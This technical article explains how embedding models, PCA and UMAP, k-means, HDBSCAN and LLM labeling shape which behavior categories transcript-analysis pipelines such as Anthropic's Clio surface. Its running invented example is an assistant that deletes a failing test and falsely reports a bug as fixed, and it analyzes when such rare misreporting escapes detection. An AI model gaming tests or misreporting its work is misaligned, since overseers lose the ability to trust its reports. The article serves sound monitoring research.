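# How embedding and clustering choices decide which categories of model behavior appear

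## How model outputs are turned into groups

People who study AI models collect more outputs than anyone can read, including chat transcripts, logs of programming sessions, and answers to test questions. They can directly count behaviors they already have in mind, such as refusing a request. To find others, they have a program sort the outputs into groups of similar texts and name each group. A behavior category is a named group that the program presents as one kind of thing. A collection might yield "debugging code", "drafting letters" and possibly "claiming success after a failed task". Whether the last one appears depends a good deal on settings that readers of the finished list don't see, such as the number of groups or the neural network that turns text into numbers.

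The core of the usual method for grouping transcripts without a preset list of behaviors is to turn each text into a list of numbers, shorten the lists, and cluster them, which means putting nearby lists into the same group. In *An Empirical Configuration Study of a Common Document Clustering Pipeline*, Eklund, Forsman and Drewes describe these steps as the de facto standard for sorting documents. Pipelines for model outputs often add an earlier step, in which somebody decides what part of each transcript to use. After clustering, a language model names the clusters, and some procedure merges them into broader groups.

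Five invented outputs of an AI assistant make the steps easier to follow.

| Output | What the assistant did | Invented embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Repaired a date parser and explained the repair at length | (4, 1, 0) |
| B | Repaired a sorting function | (4, 0, 0) |
| C | Deleted a failing test, then reported the bug as fixed | (4, 0, 1) |
| D | Wrote an e-mail asking for a refund | (0, 4, 0) |
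| E | Wrote a cover letter | (0, 3, 0) |

### Which text goes in

The pipeline's builder first chooses whether to represent each transcript by the whole conversation, the user's request alone, the model's reply alone, or a summary that a language model writes from a prompt. If the pipeline uses only the request ("make the tests pass"), C looks just like B, and no later step can separate them. A summary of what the user wanted has the same effect. A summary of how the assistant did the task might read "removed a failing test and reported success", if the summarizing model detected the removal.

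Summarizing outputs before clustering can also discard useful information. In *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings*, Petukhova, Matos-Carvalho and Fachada (2024) clustered 299 scientific abstracts and 333 web pages from both the full texts and short summaries. They compared the clusters with topics that people had assigned, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures agreement between two groupings, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The summaries lowered the ARI in seven of eight comparisons. The drop was modest with OpenAI's embeddings (0.79 to 0.71 on the web pages) and severe with those of Falcon-7b, a small open model (0.39 to 0.03 on the abstracts). However, the assigned topics were based on subject matter, which a summary written to describe behavior omits on purpose, so these results are weak evidence against using such summaries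 to look for behaviors.

### From text to numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and an embedding model is the neural network that produces it. Its developers train it to give texts with similar content similar lists. Pipeline builders usually use an existing model, so whoever trained it has already decided what counts as similar. In the table, the first number tracks code, the second prose, and the third a gap between what the assistant did and what it reported. Real embeddings are much longer, and a single number in them rarely has a plain meaning. Eklund and colleagues, for example, used a version of BERT, a Google language model, that produces 768 numbers.

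A common measure of how far apart two embeddings $u$ and $v$ lie is the cosine distance,

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the lists point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their length. B and D are at distance 1. D and E are at distance 0, although one list is longer than the other. B and C are 0.03 apart, and so are A and B. By this measure the step from an honest repair to a false one is no bigger than the step from a terse repair to a wordy one.

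The choice of embedding model tends to affect the groups more than the other choices do. Eklund and colleagues ran 1,792 combinations of settings, three times each, on three collections of labeled news articles, and concluded that the embedding had the largest effect on the result. On the Reuters articles, the best combination built on BERT reached an ARI of 0.70, against 0.13 for the best one built on Doc2Vec, an older method. Petukhova and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms with each embedding on about 19,000 newsgroup posts in 20 classes, and kept the one that best matched the labels by F1-score. K-means was the best algorithm for three of the embeddings, but its ARI was 0.52 with OpenAI's embeddings, 0.25 with a BERT-type model and 0.15 with Falcon-7b.

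### Shortening the lists

Long embeddings are harder to cluster. In very many dimensions, straight-line distances become inflated, according to *Clustering*, a user guide for the Python library scikit-learn. Points are also so spread out that dense regions are hard to find. Most pipelines therefore apply dimensionality reduction, which replaces each embedding with a shorter list of numbers. The builder chooses the method and the new length.

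PCA (principal component analysis) is the simpler of the two common methods. It subtracts the average from all points and finds the direction along which they vary most. Then it finds the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variance, and so on. The builder keeps the first few directions and drops the rest. On the five outputs the first direction already carries 96% of the variance, so keeping it alone looks reasonable. It runs roughly from prose to code, and the outputs land on it as follows:

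| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 2.23 | 2.30 | −3.38 | −2.75 |

B and C were one unit apart in the original embedding but are 0.07 apart after PCA. PCA ranks directions by variance, and a trait that appears faintly in one output in five contributes little variance.

UMAP is the other method, and McInnes and colleagues (2018), in *UMAP*, describe it as two phases. In the first, the program finds each point's nearest neighbors and links them in a graph. The link to the closest neighbor has weight 1, and the other weights fall off exponentially with the extra distance. The program scales this fall-off separately for every point, so that the weights always add up to the same total. A point in a sparse region thus gets links as strong as those of a point in a crowd, which helps to explain why UMAP does not fully preserve density. In the second phase the program lays the points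 out in fewer dimensions and moves them little by little: linked points attract each other, and randomly drawn points repel. Since it draws at random, the layout depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of a run. Three settings matter most:

- `n_neighbors` (default 15) is the number of neighbors in the first phase. Low values keep fine detail and can turn random noise into apparent structure. High values keep the broad picture, and McInnes and colleagues warn that structure smaller than the neighborhood disappears.
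- `n_components` (default 2) is the length of the new list. Two suits a plot. For clustering, the developers suggest larger values, such as 10 or 50, in UMAP's guide to its basic parameters.
- `min_dist` (default 0.1) is how tightly points may pack together in the new space.

*Using UMAP for Clustering*, the developers' guide, raises `n_neighbors` to 30 and sets `min_dist` to 0. It calls clustering UMAP output "somewhat controversial", partly because UMAP can split one real group into several. Eklund and colleagues found that `n_neighbors` values from 5 to 2,560 gave similar scores, while the number of dimensions mattered up to about 15. But their collections had at most seven categories, each with at least 515 articles, so these results may not hold for a behavior that occurs in only ten transcripts.

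### Finding the clusters

k-means needs a number $k$ from its user. It looks for $k$ centers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make the sum of squared distances from the points $x_i$ to their nearest center as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \|x_i - \mu_j\|^2.$$

K-means assigns every point to the nearest center, then moves each center to the average of its points. It repeats these two steps until no point changes groups.

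With $k = 2$ on the shortened lists, suppose the run starts badly, with centers on A and B. D and E are nearer to A, and C is nearer to B, so the first groups are {A, D, E} and {B, C}. The new centers are −1.51 and 2.27, and the sum is 14.7. A is now closer to the second center, so the groups become {D, E} and {A, B, C}. The sum drops to 0.50, and no points change groups after that. Reassigning points and recomputing centers can never increase the sum, but a run can still stop at a grouping that isn't the best, so programs often try several starts or spread out the initial centers.

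Raising $k$ to 3 still does not give C its own cluster. Splitting off A gives the lowest sum, 0.20, because the reduction left C very close to B. On the original embeddings, splitting off A and splitting off C would have given equal sums.

k-means also works best on round clusters of similar spread, and it gives every point a cluster, however odd the point. HDBSCAN drops both constraints. It finds dense regions of any shape, arrives at the number of clusters without being told, and leaves some points unassigned. Its developers explain it in five steps in their guide *How HDBSCAN Works*:

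1. For each point, measure the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, the core distance. (This $k$ has nothing to do with the number of clusters.) Then redefine the distance between two points as the largest of three numbers: the two core distances and the ordinary distance between them. Points in sparse areas move away from everything else.
2. Connect all points by the cheapest possible set of links under the new distance.
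3. Remove links from the longest down. The points fall apart into pieces, then smaller pieces, and the sequence forms a tree.
4. Walk down the tree with a minimum cluster size in hand (`min_cluster_size`). When a split produces a piece smaller than the minimum, treat that piece as points dropping out of a cluster that carries on. Only a split into two large enough pieces counts as a real one.
5. Score each cluster by how long its points stay in it, $\sum_p (\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}})$, where $\lambda$ is one over the distance at which a point leaves or the cluster first appears. Keep the best-scoring clusters that do not overlap.

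Points outside every chosen cluster are noise points. With a minimum cluster size of 3, D and E could not form a cluster of their own.

Changing the minimum cluster size can have surprising effects. In hdbscan's guide to parameter selection, the developers cluster a small set of handwritten digits. When they raise the minimum from 15 to 30, some clusters merge. At 60, only two clusters are left and most points have become noise, although some of the lost clusters surely had more than 60 members. This happens because the software also sets `min_samples`, the $k$ of step 1, equal to the minimum size unless the user sets it separately. When the developers hold `min_samples` at 15, most of the old clusters return.

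The reduction and the clustering method also interact, as UMAP's clustering guide shows with 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Given the correct number of clusters, ten, k-means reached an ARI of 0.37. After PCA to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN clustered 17% of the images almost perfectly and labeled the rest as noise. After UMAP, the same HDBSCAN settings clustered 99% of the images, with an ARI of 0.92. The example is a showcase for UMAP, on data its developers call simple. Still, changing the reduction moved about four in five images from noise into a cluster.

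In UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the developers call k-means a poor choice for clustering its output because the clusters may not be round. Eklund and colleagues found only weak support for this on news articles. HDBSCAN did slightly better overall, but k-means after UMAP had the highest adjusted Rand index (ARI) of any method on one of the three collections. However, Eklund and colleagues had turned off HDBSCAN's noise points and assigned every article to its most likely cluster.

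### Names and broader groups

To name the numbered groups, the pipeline gives a language model a sample of texts from each cluster, sometimes with texts from outside the cluster for contrast, and asks for a short title. The builder writes the prompt and sets the sample size. For {A, B, C}, a likely title is "Fixing bugs in code", which describes two of the outputs but not the third. This is an example of absorption, in which outputs that show a rare behavior end up in a larger cluster whose label does not mention it.

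A million transcripts may give thousands of clusters, too many to read through, so pipelines merge these base clusters into broader groups. Some ask a language model to do it, as Anthropic's system Clio does. The classical alternative is an algorithm that J. H. Ward published in 1963. It starts with every item as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total sum of squared distances. For clusters of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ with centers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the addition is

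$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2.$$

On the shortened lists, B and C merge first, at 0.003. D and E follow at 0.20, and A joins B and C at 0.30. The last merge, code with prose, is at 31.4. Someone then has to choose where to cut the tree. The jump from 0.30 to 31.4 makes two groups look like the obvious choice, but real collections seldom have such a clear jump. The factor in front favors merging small clusters, so if two clusters are equally far from a big one, the smaller merges with it first.

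### Judging a grouping

The silhouette score needs no outside information. For a point $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the average over all points describes the grouping. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters. In {A, B, C} and {D, E}, output C scores 0.78 on the original embeddings and 0.93 on the shortened lists. The score went up because the reduction had removed what made C different. Something similar happened when Petukhova and colleagues summarized their web pages and embedded them with LLaMA-2, an open model by Meta: in the best run on each version, the silhouette score rose from 0.14 to 0.55 while the ARI sank from 0.21 to 0.04.

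Other measures compare a grouping with known labels or with a second grouping of the same items. Suppose a reader sorts the five outputs by hand into {A, B}, {C} and {D, E}, while the pipeline returns {A, B, C} and {D, E}. Five outputs make ten pairs. Both groupings put A with B and D with E, and both separate the six pairs that mix code with prose. They disagree about A–C and B–C. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, here eight of ten, or 0.8.

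Some of it would happen by luck. The pipeline joined four pairs of ten and the reader two, so random groupings with the same cluster sizes would both join a given pair with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and both separate it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Chance agreement is therefore 0.56, and

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{0.8 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.55.$$

One misplaced output affects the ARI much more in a set of five than in a large set. Suppose a pipeline sorts 10,000 outputs into two equal groups, code and prose, and puts ten false repairs in the code group. Its ARI against the reader's three groups (code, prose and false repairs) is 0.998, even though it missed the false repairs, the one behavior worth finding.

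Normalized mutual information (NMI) is the amount of information an item's cluster gives about its label, divided by the average entropy of the two groupings, a measure of how finely each splits the items. It runs from 0 to 1. The NMI between the pipeline's grouping and the reader's is 0.78. A program that put each of the five outputs in its own cluster would score 0.79, because every cluster would be pure, but its ARI would be 0. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the part due to chance. Eklund and colleagues prefer AMI when a collection has both large and small groups, and ARI when the true groups are large and about equal in size.

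All these label-based scores depend on the granularity of the labels, meaning how finely or coarsely someone chose to group the data. On the Reuters articles, which had seven labels, the ARI for BERT, UMAP and k-means was highest at seven clusters. Eklund and colleagues also scored the same setup by topic coherence, which uses no labels and measures how well a cluster's top keywords belong together, and the best result had 224 clusters.

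### Is there a correct grouping?

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gave this question a formal answer of sorts. He considered any rule that takes the distances between items and returns a grouping, and wrote down three properties one might want from it:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
- Richness: for every possible grouping there are some distances for which the rule returns it.
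- Consistency: shrinking distances inside groups and stretching distances between groups leaves the grouping as it was.

No clustering rule can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together, but any two are compatible. Kleinberg illustrated this with single linkage, which keeps joining the nearest items until it meets a stopping condition. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. k-means with a preset $k$ also violates richness, because setting $k$ to 1,000 normally produces 1,000 categories, whatever the transcripts contain.

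Some groupings can still be better than others, and clusters can still be real, because the theorem covers only rules that must work for every possible set of distances and use no other information. Someone looking for false claims of success has a reason to prefer one grouping over another that the distances don't capture. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the distances are any good, which depends on the embedding.

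Consistency is the property people dispute most. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) point out that shrinking the distances inside a cluster can pull it into two tight halves, which a consistent rule must still treat as one cluster. A tree of nested clusters can contain both the whole and its halves, and they prove that suitably adapted versions of all three properties can hold together for methods that output such trees. Ward's method does not satisfy them. Uncountably many other methods do, and these can disagree with one another, though any finite number of them have in common a core set of sufficiently well-separated clusters. Code and prose in the toy example are well separated in this sense. C lies exactly as close to B as A does, so whether C gets its own branch depends on the method.

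## A worked example of when a rare behavior gets its own cluster

In the toy collection, the false repair C was a single output. Suppose instead that an assistant falsely reports a fix 50 times, alongside 10,000 ordinary outputs, and that the embedding puts those 50 near one another and a little apart from the honest repairs. Whether k-means gives them their own cluster depends on how many there are, how many other outputs would share their cluster, how far away those other outputs are, and how spread out they are. The calculation below applies the k-means objective to invented numbers and does not come from a published source.

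### The separation condition

Take a cluster with $n$ common outputs and $m$ rare ones, whose centers lie a distance $d$ apart. While the two groups share a cluster, the shared center sits on the line between them, at distance $\frac{n}{m+n}d$ from the rare center and $\frac{m}{m+n}d$ from the common one. Sharing therefore adds this much to the sum of squared distances:

$$m\left(\frac{n}{m+n}d\right)^2 + n\left(\frac{m}{m+n}d\right)^2 = \frac{mn}{m+n}\,d^2.$$

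Giving the rare group its own center reduces the within-cluster sum of squares by that amount, which is also the increase Ward's method calculates for merging the two groups. When $m$ is small, it is nearly $m d^2$.

The extra center could instead split another cluster. Suppose that cluster holds $n$ common outputs with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread and variance $\sigma^2$ along its widest axis. Splitting it at the middle of that axis puts the two new centers $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about $0.8\sigma$) to either side of the old one. This lowers the average squared distance from an output to its center by $(2/\pi)\sigma^2$, and the total by $n \cdot (2/\pi)\sigma^2$.

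That cut is useless to a reader, since it divides one kind of output into two arbitrary halves. But k-means only minimizes the sum, so the next center goes to the rare group only if

$$\frac{m}{m+n} > \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

Whether a rare behavior gets its own cluster depends partly on its share of the larger cluster that contains it. Fifty outputs may be enough in a cluster of 500 and too few in a cluster of 5,000.

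### Ten thousand common outputs

Suppose the 10,000 common outputs form equal clusters with $\sigma^2 = 0.02$. Many embedding models return vectors of length 1, for which the squared distance is twice the cosine distance. A $d^2$ of 0.5 then corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.25, and a $d^2$ of 0.05 to 0.025, slightly less than the cosine distance of 0.03 between the honest repair B and the false repair C.

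With $d^2 = 0.5$, the rare group needs to make up more than 2.5% of its cluster to be separated. If the common outputs form five clusters of 2,000, the 50 false repairs are 2.4% of the cluster that contains them. Separating them would lower the sum of squared distances by 24.4, while halving another cluster would lower it by 25.5, so k-means halves the other cluster. With six clusters of about 1,667, separating the false repairs lowers the sum by 24.3 and halving another cluster lowers it by 21.2, so the false repairs get the next center.

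| Rare outputs | $d^2$ | Share needed | Largest common cluster that allows it | Common clusters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 1,913 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 25.5% | 146 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 382 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 25.5% | 29 | 342 |

The embedding sets $d$, and $k$ sets $n$, so a builder can make up for a weakness in one with the other. If the embedding barely registers false claims, a builder can use 69 clusters to find what six would reveal with a better embedding. But most of the additional clusters are arbitrary pieces of ordinary topics, which somebody has to read or merge.

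A builder looking for unknown behaviors can't work out the right $k$ in advance, because $m$ and $d$ are also unknown. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Clio even for a known behavior, because Anthropic has not disclosed its $k$. At any given $k$, one behavior can get its own category while another, equally frequent, is merged into "Fixing bugs in code" because the embedding model places it closer to its neighbors. The list of categories is therefore a poor guide to which behaviors are common.

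### Where the assumptions matter

The calculation assumes equal clusters, a constant $\sigma^2$ and a k-means run that finds the best possible grouping. It also compares only two uses of one extra center and keeps the other centers fixed.

The table is probably too pessimistic because it holds $\sigma^2$ constant. Splitting a Gaussian cluster in half leaves each half with 36% of the original variance along the axis of the split. If the outputs vary along only a few axes, as they do after strong dimensionality reduction, further splits soon reduce the squared error very little, so the rare group gets its own center with fewer clusters. If hundreds of axes have similar variance, each split hardly changes $\sigma^2$.

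Assuming equal Gaussian clusters errs in the other direction, because real clusters often contain two topics. Splitting a cluster of $n$ outputs into two equal topics a distance $D$ apart reduces the within-cluster sum of squares by $(n/4)D^2$. With $n = 2{,}000$ and $D^2 = 0.5$, that is 250, about ten times the reduction from giving the 50 false repairs their own cluster. Large clusters with two topics that far apart are therefore split before the rare group gets its own cluster.

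The groups may also overlap. k-means draws the border halfway between two centers. If the common outputs vary as much in that direction as along their widest axis, then at $d^2 = 0.05$ the border is only 0.8 standard deviations from the common center, and about 21% of the common outputs would lie on the wrong side. With 145 honest repairs, about 31 would be grouped with the 50 false ones, and a language model that names the cluster from a sample may well miss what the majority have in common. At $d^2 = 0.5$, only about 0.6% would lie on the wrong side.

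A k-means run often doesn't reach the best possible grouping. If it starts from seven randomly chosen outputs, the chance that at least one of them is a false repair is about 3%. With 70 starting points it is 29%. Centers move during a run, so k-means can sometimes recover from a bad start, but Fränti and Sieranoja found in *How much can k-means be improved by using better initialization and repeats?* that when clusters are well separated, the result depends completely on the start. When clusters overlap, a better start cut the share of wrong clusters from 15% to 6% on their benchmark, and 100 repeats cut it to 1%. Restarts therefore help least when the rare behavior is most distinct. In that case, it matters more to use a starting rule that favors points far from the centers already chosen, such as k-means++.

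Some software goes further and takes centers away from small groups. Weiss (2026), in *Small Is Not Dead*, examined e-means, a fast variant of k-means in FAISS, a widely used library for searching and clustering embeddings. The algorithm processes data in small batches. After every five batches, it takes the center from any cluster whose running count is below a tenth of the average and uses it to split a large cluster. Weiss generated 20 groups of 2,000 points and three distant groups of 80, and asked for 23 clusters. In all ten runs, k-means++ placed a starting center on every small group, and e-means had removed all three of those centers after five passes over the data.

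The same rule would undo the result in the table if it were applied to the false repairs. With six common clusters and one rare one, the average size is 1,436 and the cutoff is 144, so a cluster of 50 would lose its center. It would keep its center only with 21 or more clusters, which would bring the cutoff below 50.

Weiss proposes removing a small cluster only if the squared distance from its center to another center is at most four times the mean squared error. The rule is based on a bound similar to the saving above. If a center is the average of its $m$ points, removing it raises the sum of squared distances by at most $m d^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest other center. On KDD Cup 99, a dataset with small isolated groups, this rule lowered the error by roughly 25–80%. On three embedding collections it changed nothing, because the small clusters there were redundant.

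That last result is some evidence that small, far-off groups are uncommon in ordinary embeddings. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviors, which may form small groups that are only moderately far off. For example, if the common outputs had a variance of 0.02 along each of seven axes, their mean squared error would be 0.14. Weiss's test would then count the rare center as close, because its $d^2$ of 0.5 is less than four times that error, 0.56, so the test would not protect the false repairs.

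### The pull toward equal sizes

Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, showed that k-means tends to produce clusters of relatively uniform size, whatever the true sizes are, which fits its preference for halving big clusters. The coefficient of variation of the cluster sizes (their standard deviation divided by their mean) was usually between about 0.3 and 1.0. They also found that entropy, a common measure of cluster purity, favors algorithms that even out the sizes, so a clustering can lose the small groups and still score well.

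He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, gives the explanation for two clusters. Minimizing the k-means sum is then the same as maximizing

$$N_1 N_2\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ the centers. At a fixed distance between centers, equal sizes give the largest value. For 10,000 outputs, a 5,000–5,000 split has a product of 25 million and a 50–9,950 split has one of about 0.5 million. The small group needs about 50 times the squared distance to make up for it.

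A distant enough group overcomes this tendency. The grouping from the table, six clusters of 1,667 and one of 50, is compatible with the finding of Xiong and colleagues because its coefficient of variation is about 0.4, well inside the range they reported.

Demonstrations on artificial data seem to disagree for the same reason. Roth's *Demonstration of k-means assumptions*, an example in scikit-learn's documentation, shows k-means recovering groups of very uneven size. In *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021), k-means grouped only 73% of the points correctly in a set with groups of 2,000, 500 and 500, although the three groups are visible in the plot. By the arithmetic above, splitting the large group in half lowers the sum of squared distances by $1{,}273\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the large group's standard deviation, and merging the two small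 groups raises it by 250 times the squared distance between their centers. The wrong grouping therefore scores better under k-means if those centers are less than about $2.3\sigma$ apart. If they are farther apart, a poor choice of starting centers is the more likely cause of the error.

The remedies in the literature mostly address size:

- Raise $k$ beyond the true number of groups. In *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017), k-means failed on three groups of uneven size when asked for three clusters, and did better with six.
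- Merge afterwards. He notes that methods which first make many small clusters and then join adjacent ones tend to be slow, because their running time usually grows with the square of the collection.
- Give points in small clusters more weight. According to He, this also gives outliers more weight.
- Make centers repel each other, which is He's own proposal. Large clusters repel more strongly, so centers don't crowd into them. On 20 datasets it was competitive with the standard methods when groups were balanced and clearly better when they were not.

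None of this helps when the embedding gives false and honest repairs nearly the same numbers.

Other clustering algorithms have different biases. *A Data Distribution View of Clustering Algorithms* reports that average linkage, which merges clusters by the average distance between their members, produces clusters of very unequal sizes, with a coefficient of variation between 1.0 and 2.5. The manual for the statistics package SAS, in *Characteristics of Methods for Clustering Observations*, advises people who don't know what clusters to expect to include at least one relatively unbiased method, such as one based on density. That advice applies to anyone looking for unknown behaviors.

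### A behavior scattered over many topics

The 50 false repairs so far shared a common center. But an assistant can falsely claim success in programming, travel booking, tax questions or spreadsheets, and an embedding that mostly reflects subject matter will place each case near other examples on the same topic.

Suppose the false claim shifts every affected output by the same distance $d$ in the same direction. If an output stays in its topic's cluster, the shift adds about $d^2$ to its squared distance from the center. In a cluster that collected the false claims from all topics, the added amount would be $R^2$ on average, where $R^2$ is the mean squared distance of the topics from their common center. A separate cluster for the behavior therefore lowers the total squared distance only if $d^2$ is larger than $R^2$. When two typical topics have a squared distance of 1, $R^2$ is 0.5, and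 even with the strong embedding in the table, $d^2$ would only equal $R^2$.

Raising $k$ changes neither number. It can separate the behavior topic by topic, but then each topic's small batch has to meet the condition on its own. With 50 false claims spread over 25 topics, two in each, this takes about 131 clusters at $d^2 = 0.5$ and about 1,709 at $d^2 = 0.05$. At 1,709 clusters, the average common cluster has six members. The false claims would form 25 tiny clusters, probably named after topics such as travel and taxes, and someone would still have to notice that they all contain the same behavior.

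A more promising approach is to reduce $R^2$, either by embedding a summary that omits the topic or by computing distances from something other than text. *FailureScope* (2026) groups test tasks mainly by which models pass and fail them, and 86.7% of its clusters contain tasks from at least two benchmarks.

### Small groups in HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN requires a cluster to have at least `min_cluster_size` members, whether the collection has ten thousand outputs or a million, whereas the limit in k-means is a share of the collection. The default in scikit-learn is 5, so ten false repairs can form a cluster if they are denser than the space around them. Scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm* warns that values that are too small produce false sub-clusters. Users generally raise the setting, and at 15 the ten false repairs can't form a cluster.

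Where the false repairs go instead depends on how far away they are, because HDBSCAN removes the longest links first. Suppose the cluster "repairing code" splits off from the rest at a distance of 0.6 and HDBSCAN keeps it in the final result. If the false repairs separate at 0.4, they drop out of a cluster that already exists, and HDBSCAN still counts them as weak members, so they are absorbed as in k-means. If they separate at 0.8, before "repairing code" has formed, they become noise points.

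For someone looking for rare behaviors, having them labeled as noise is the better outcome, because a reader can at least go through the unassigned outputs. That is only practical if there are few of them, and in the handwritten digits example HDBSCAN left 83% of the images unassigned.

A small group can also fail to form a cluster because of `min_samples`, the number of neighbors that HDBSCAN uses to judge density. If `min_samples` is 50, the fiftieth neighbor of each of the ten false repairs must be some other kind of output. All ten then look like points in a sparse region, however close together they are, and lowering `min_cluster_size` to 5 doesn't put them in a cluster. The hdbscan developers' guide describes larger values of `min_samples` as more conservative, meaning that more points become noise and clusters shrink to the densest areas. In the guide's digits example, most of the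 digits ended up in clusters with `min_cluster_size` at 60 and `min_samples` at 1. The R function *hdbscan* uses one setting, `minPts`, for both purposes, so users can't adjust them separately.

### Small groups in UMAP

When UMAP runs before clustering, it can erase the separation between a tiny group and the points around it. With the default of 15 neighbors, each member of a group of ten has only nine fellow members to link to, so at least five of its links lead outside the group.

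UMAP scales each output's link weights to a fixed total, the base-2 logarithm of `n_neighbors`, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbors. No single link can weigh more than 1. In a group of three, an output's two links to fellow members account for at most 2, so at least 1.9 has to go to outsiders, no matter how far away they are, and the layout then pulls the group toward them. In a group of ten, the nine inside links can take up nearly the whole total. The outside links then have little weight if the group is well separated, but more if it is only slightly separated.

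With the 30 neighbors that UMAP's developers suggest for clustering, the weights from each output to its neighbors total 4.9, so in any group of five or fewer outputs, some of that weight must go to outputs outside the group.

### How many cases there are to find

A behavior that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 will turn up about ten times in a million conversations. A sample of 10,000 has roughly a 10% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance of at least one case, the sample needs about 300,000 conversations. HDBSCAN's default minimum cluster size in scikit-learn is five, and a 95% chance of at least five cases needs a sample of about 915,000.

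Such behaviors still matter because users have far more conversations with a model than its developers can sample. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in use. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, this behavior would occur a thousand times daily.

Collecting more transcripts helps HDBSCAN, because the number of cases eventually passes the minimum cluster size. It changes little for k-means, because the cases' share of the data stays the same. Ten cases in a million need about 2,600 clusters at $d^2 = 0.5$ and about 34,000 at $d^2 = 0.05$, and a hundred cases in ten million need just as many. At a given $d^2$, only raising the share lowers that number, for instance by filtering out ordinary conversations before clustering.

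## Clio: thousands of clusters merged into a hierarchy

A rare behavior that gets its own cluster can still be hidden when a pipeline merges its base clusters into broader groups. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described in unusual detail its pipeline Clio, which it built to learn how people use Claude without having employees read their chats. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) applied the pipeline to a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat website. Analysts see only the names, descriptions and sizes of groups, and can click down from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones.

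### A question for every conversation

Clio first records several attributes of each conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. A program computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers a question. The paper's main results use the answers to questions about what the user wanted, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" Haiku answers in at most two English sentences and leaves out names and other proper nouns. The developers supply the first words of each answer ("The task is to") so that all the answers have the same form.

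Clio clusters conversations by one of these written answers. The other facets, such as the conversation's language or a 1-to-5 score for how concerning it is, only describe the finished clusters. So the analyst's question largely decides which categories can appear. For example, a question about what the user wanted can't separate false repairs from honest ones. Clio also accepts questions about how the assistant did the work, but in 2024 Anthropic published results mainly for topics and tasks.

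Leaving out proper nouns protects users but hides some behaviors. Tamkin and colleagues concede that their privacy measures may keep Clio from finding discussions of particular public figures or organizations. If an assistant gave worse advice about one company's products than about its competitors', summaries without company names would not show it.

How Anthropic draws the sample also matters. For the million-conversation study, it picked conversations at random, so long and short ones counted equally. For a comparison of languages, it picked Claude's replies at random and then kept one per conversation, which favors long conversations. Behaviors that appear mostly late in long sessions make up a larger share of this second kind of sample.

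### Base clusters and their names

Clio turns each answer into 768 numbers with all-mpnet-base-v2, an open embedding model, and runs k-means on all 768. It uses UMAP only to place conversations on a two-dimensional map, with 15 neighbors and a minimum distance of 0. UMAP's trouble with tiny groups can therefore affect what analysts notice on the map, but not which cluster a conversation joins.

Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods and found that k-means worked surprisingly well. They attribute this to conversations forming a continuum, with few clear gaps between kinds. If so, many borders between base clusters are arbitrary, much like the one between the two halves in the worked example, and another run could put them elsewhere.

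A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words for each cluster. It works from 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that lie closest to the cluster's center. The outside summaries help the model describe what sets the cluster apart, since without them it might give dozens of neighboring clusters the same name, such as "Help with code".

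The naming prompt also requires a name that fits most of the summaries "rather than reflecting only one or two". That is sensible for a list of topics, but it makes rare members easy to miss. In the earlier example, 50 false repairs sat in a cluster with 2,000 honest ones. A sample of 50 from that cluster would contain 1.2 false repairs on average, and about 30% of such samples would contain none. Even when one or two appear, Claude has instructions to leave them out of the name.

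### From 1,000 clusters to 10

The system that merges the base clusters works upward, one level at a time, and at each level it does the following:

1. It embeds the name and description of every cluster, using the same embedding model.
2. It groups these embeddings with k-means into neighborhoods of 40 clusters on average, because all the names together might not fit into what Claude can read at once.
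3. For each neighborhood, Claude proposes broader categories. It also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighborhood, so that a theme on the border doesn't get counted twice or missed.
4. Claude goes through the proposals from all neighborhoods and merges those that overlap.
5. Claude assigns every lower cluster to one of the remaining categories. Clio shuffles the list each time, since the order might influence the choice.
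6. Claude writes a new name and description for each category, based on the clusters it received.

Claude builds the hierarchy by sorting cluster labels, without using the conversations themselves, so it cannot correct a base cluster's misleading label at the higher levels.

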